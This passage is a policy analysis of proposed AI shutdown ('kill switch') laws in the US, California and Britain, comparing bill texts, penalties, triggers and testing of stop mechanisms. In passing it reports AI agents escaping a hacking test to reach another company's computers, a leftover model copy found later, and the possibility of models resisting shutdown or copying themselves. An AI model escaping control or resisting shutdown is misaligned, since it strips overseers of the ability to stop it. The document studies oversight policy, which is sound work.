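The bill would set fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking its general requirements and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. A company whose model brings in more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, could pay the maximum fine and still take in more than it lost. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, which might be a stronger threat to such a company.

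### Where the summaries depart from the bill

Several accounts of the bill differ from its text. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives the maximum penalty as $20 million per violation. The bill sets the fine per day, so the maximum for defying an order for ten days would be $200 million. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that CISA would decide which incidents count, but the bill lets the agency redefine only the companies and systems covered.

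The sponsors' description of the bill is also broader than its text. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm" and presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face attack and the June dispute over Anthropic's models. But the text allows a stop only after an incident has happened. In June, Amazon's researchers had found a way past a model's safeguards, which is not one of the four triggers, so the Secretary probably could not have used this power to withdraw the models.

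The Hugging Face case is harder to classify because the bill excludes incidents in structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they escaped. The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents reached another company's computers. The bill would be better if it stated this directly, since escape from a test is one of the events that prompted it.

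### Other bills in Congress

The Indian Express (2026) described the Kill Switch Act as stalled in September. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September, ITPro reports. Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would instead have the national standards institute, NIST, develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents.

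The newest proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is an outline rather than a bill. Three members of the House released it on 19 November, according to Bureau of AI's risk management blog post *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The outline includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The post objects that this phrase describes a judgement rather than a measurement, so officials would have to decide under pressure what evidence is enough.

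Exact numbers can become outdated. Stock exchanges' triggers, for example, became too sensitive over time because they were set in index points. A law could combine a general standard with examples that an agency updates each year. The Kill Switch Act allows such updates for the companies and systems it covers, but not for its triggers.

### California's veto and its return to the idea

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have obliged developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant halting the model's training, the model itself and any derivatives under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write down when it would use this capability, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

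*California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly criticised the bill. Opponents called some of its requirements technically infeasible.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. Neither objection was to shutdown itself. On the same day, the Governor of California's office (2024) announced that he had signed a law expanding the state's assessment of AI threats to critical infrastructure.

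Newsom returned to the idea after the Hugging Face attack. His executive order of 18 September 2026 gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. It did not require any company to install a switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the proposals the officials and experts had to develop, including a kill switch for the most advanced models and continuing checks by an independent organisation that the switch works.

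Under the measures described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The announcement does not name the official who would give the order.

According to Al Bayan, a Dubai newspaper, the developer would have the first responsibility for containing a fault. The state could intervene only if there was a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and the developer could not or would not act. The state's order would remain in force while the developer challenged it in court.

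CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports on a proposal that would require developers of large AI systems to show they can shut their models down. Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 also applies to this proposal, because the requirement might not cover a smaller company with a dangerous specialised model.

These are recommendations, and from 7 December legislators can introduce bills to enact them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law".

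### Britain's refusal

The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The argument quoted in the headline is that superintelligent systems created in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. A British switch would do little against a model running on American servers.

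Supporters of a switch rightly point out that it would reduce harm from more ordinary dangers, such as a faulty service, even if it offered no protection against an attack from abroad. A British order could not halt training in California, but it could require a supplier to stop serving British hospitals or a data centre in Britain to disconnect a customer.

An American government order can also already cut off AI models used in Britain. When an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, British customers lost them too. A British power to order a stop would not have restored those models, but the British government would have to find out which public services depend on which models to prepare to use it.

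### Should a government be able to order a shutdown?

The best argument for letting the government order a stop is that a company may refuse to stop its own system. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues that no law guarantees that the biggest developers can shut down a malfunctioning system, and that Congress should address this before a crisis. The June withdrawal supports his argument, since the government had to use export controls to deal with a gap in a model's safeguards. A government is also supposed to consider harm to third parties, which a company has less reason to do.

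Speed is a weaker argument, because slow detection caused most of the delay in OpenAI's July stop, and a government cannot order a stop for something it has not heard about. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it. The deadline would have been 3 August, counting from OpenAI's alert on 19 July, which is three weeks after the attack ended. A report within California's proposed limit of 48 hours would still have come too late to prevent the attack, but officials could then have pressed OpenAI to look for the remaining copy of the model, which its staff did not find until 29 July.

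#### Misuse

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use these powers, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. An official could stop a company's model because it competed with a friend's product or embarrassed the government. The Kill Switch Act offers some protection by requiring consultation, a proportionate response and a report to Congress.

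The appeal is the weak point, because the order stays in force while the Secretary who issued it reconsiders. Suspending every order during an appeal would be worse, since any company could then delay an emergency stop by filing a petition. A better compromise would be an order that takes effect at once but lapses after three days unless a judge extends it. The government could still act immediately, but it would have to produce evidence quickly.

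Hackers might also misuse a switch, The Indian Express notes. Under the Kill Switch Act, the government sends an order to the company, which keeps the controls. This reduces the risk because no government computer needs direct access to the model. Criminals could still forge an order, so companies would need a reliable way to verify one within minutes.

#### Economic damage

Gary Barlet fears harm to businesses, and The Indian Express warns that abruptly stopping AI could also disrupt power grids and financial systems. But Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says in the sponsors' announcement that "brakes are the reason cars go fast," meaning that companies that can stop their agents will win customers' trust and use the agents for more important work. His prediction is plausible but untested, and even if it is right, it would not help a hospital that has lost a tool it depends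 on.

A stop need not be total. The Kill Switch Act requires CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but does not repeat that requirement for the emergency order, where the risk is greatest. Adding it there would encourage the Secretary to check what depends on a model before shutting it down.

#### No single switch

Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point argues in ITPro that AI is on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, and "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. This is a good objection to the phrase "kill switch", but a weaker one to the legal power to order a stop, because an emergency usually involves a particular model or group of agents, and stopping those may be enough.

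Her objection does show that an order must reach whoever controls the effective stop. As Feldgoise and colleagues note, that may not be the developer. Under the Kill Switch Act, orders can go only to covered companies, so the Secretary might have no power over a network operator that could cut off an attack. California's approach is more practical here because developers would have to prepare their protocols with cloud providers, according to Al Bayan.

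#### Models beyond reach

A government cannot order a developer to switch off copies that other people have downloaded. California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan. In an August interview posted by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu called for his bill to pass this year and based his case on "closed-weight" models, which developers keep on servers they control.

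Darren Guccione of Keeper Security gives the best reply in ITPro. He accepts that a switch would not address every risk, but says it would set a minimum that leading developers must meet. A law that covers only hosted models is still useful if those models can do serious damage, as OpenAI's did in July. It becomes less useful if open models catch up, or if criminals move to them because nobody can switch them off.

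### Requiring a stop and requiring proof that it works

Most of the Kill Switch Act's triggers describe a system that is already escaping control. If a model is interfering with its own shutdown, an order to its developer achieves nothing unless the developer has another stop that works. Yet the bill requires no test of the stop before an emergency. The texts differ widely on this point:

| Text | Status in November 2026 | Time limit for the stop | Tests of the stop | Independent check |
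|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with duties for school uses from December 2027 | None for the button | By the provider, before sale | Not required for the school uses |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | None | None before an emergency | Government audit after an order |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | "Promptly" | None specified | Yearly outside audit |
| Newsom's September order | In force, but requires no switch | None | Left to the experts | Proposed, on a continuing basis |
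| California's November recommendations | Not yet a bill | "Immediate" | Demonstration and periodic tests | Proposed |

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to test that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, against measures and thresholds they set beforehand. These requirements include human oversight, so a provider that offers a "stop" button has to test it. For the school uses, however, the provider carries out the whole conformity assessment itself, and developers' own tests tend to miss some problems.

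The Kill Switch Act would provide for verifying a stop only after an order, through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data, when a failure would already have done harm. CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. The bill also excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tested its switch could therefore discover a defect during an emergency and still have 30 days to fix it without breaking the law.

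Suppose ten companies each had a stop that failed in one emergency out of 20, like the school's stop with yearly tests. If the faults were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one company's stop was broken on any given day, even though all ten could honestly report having a stop.

Many organisations appear to have no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. ITPro reports that 79% lacked one in a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such a gap. The survey also covered organisations that use AI, not the few developers that the Kill Switch Act would bind.

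California's proposals come closest to requiring proof that a shutdown works. Their independent tests would check that an advanced model cannot resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers, according to Al Bayan. But testers cannot measure compliance with words such as "immediate" and "promptly". A usable rule might require a developer to show in a test that it can end every run of a model within ten minutes of an order, at the model's busiest time and with one control system disabled, and to repeat the test after each major update.

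The testers would also need protection from the companies they test. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The November recommendations include licensing auditors, revoking the licences of those that lose their independence, and considering whether state officials should assign evaluations to them. Having officials assign evaluations would remove the most direct pressure, because a company could no longer replace an auditor that reported a broken stop mechanism.
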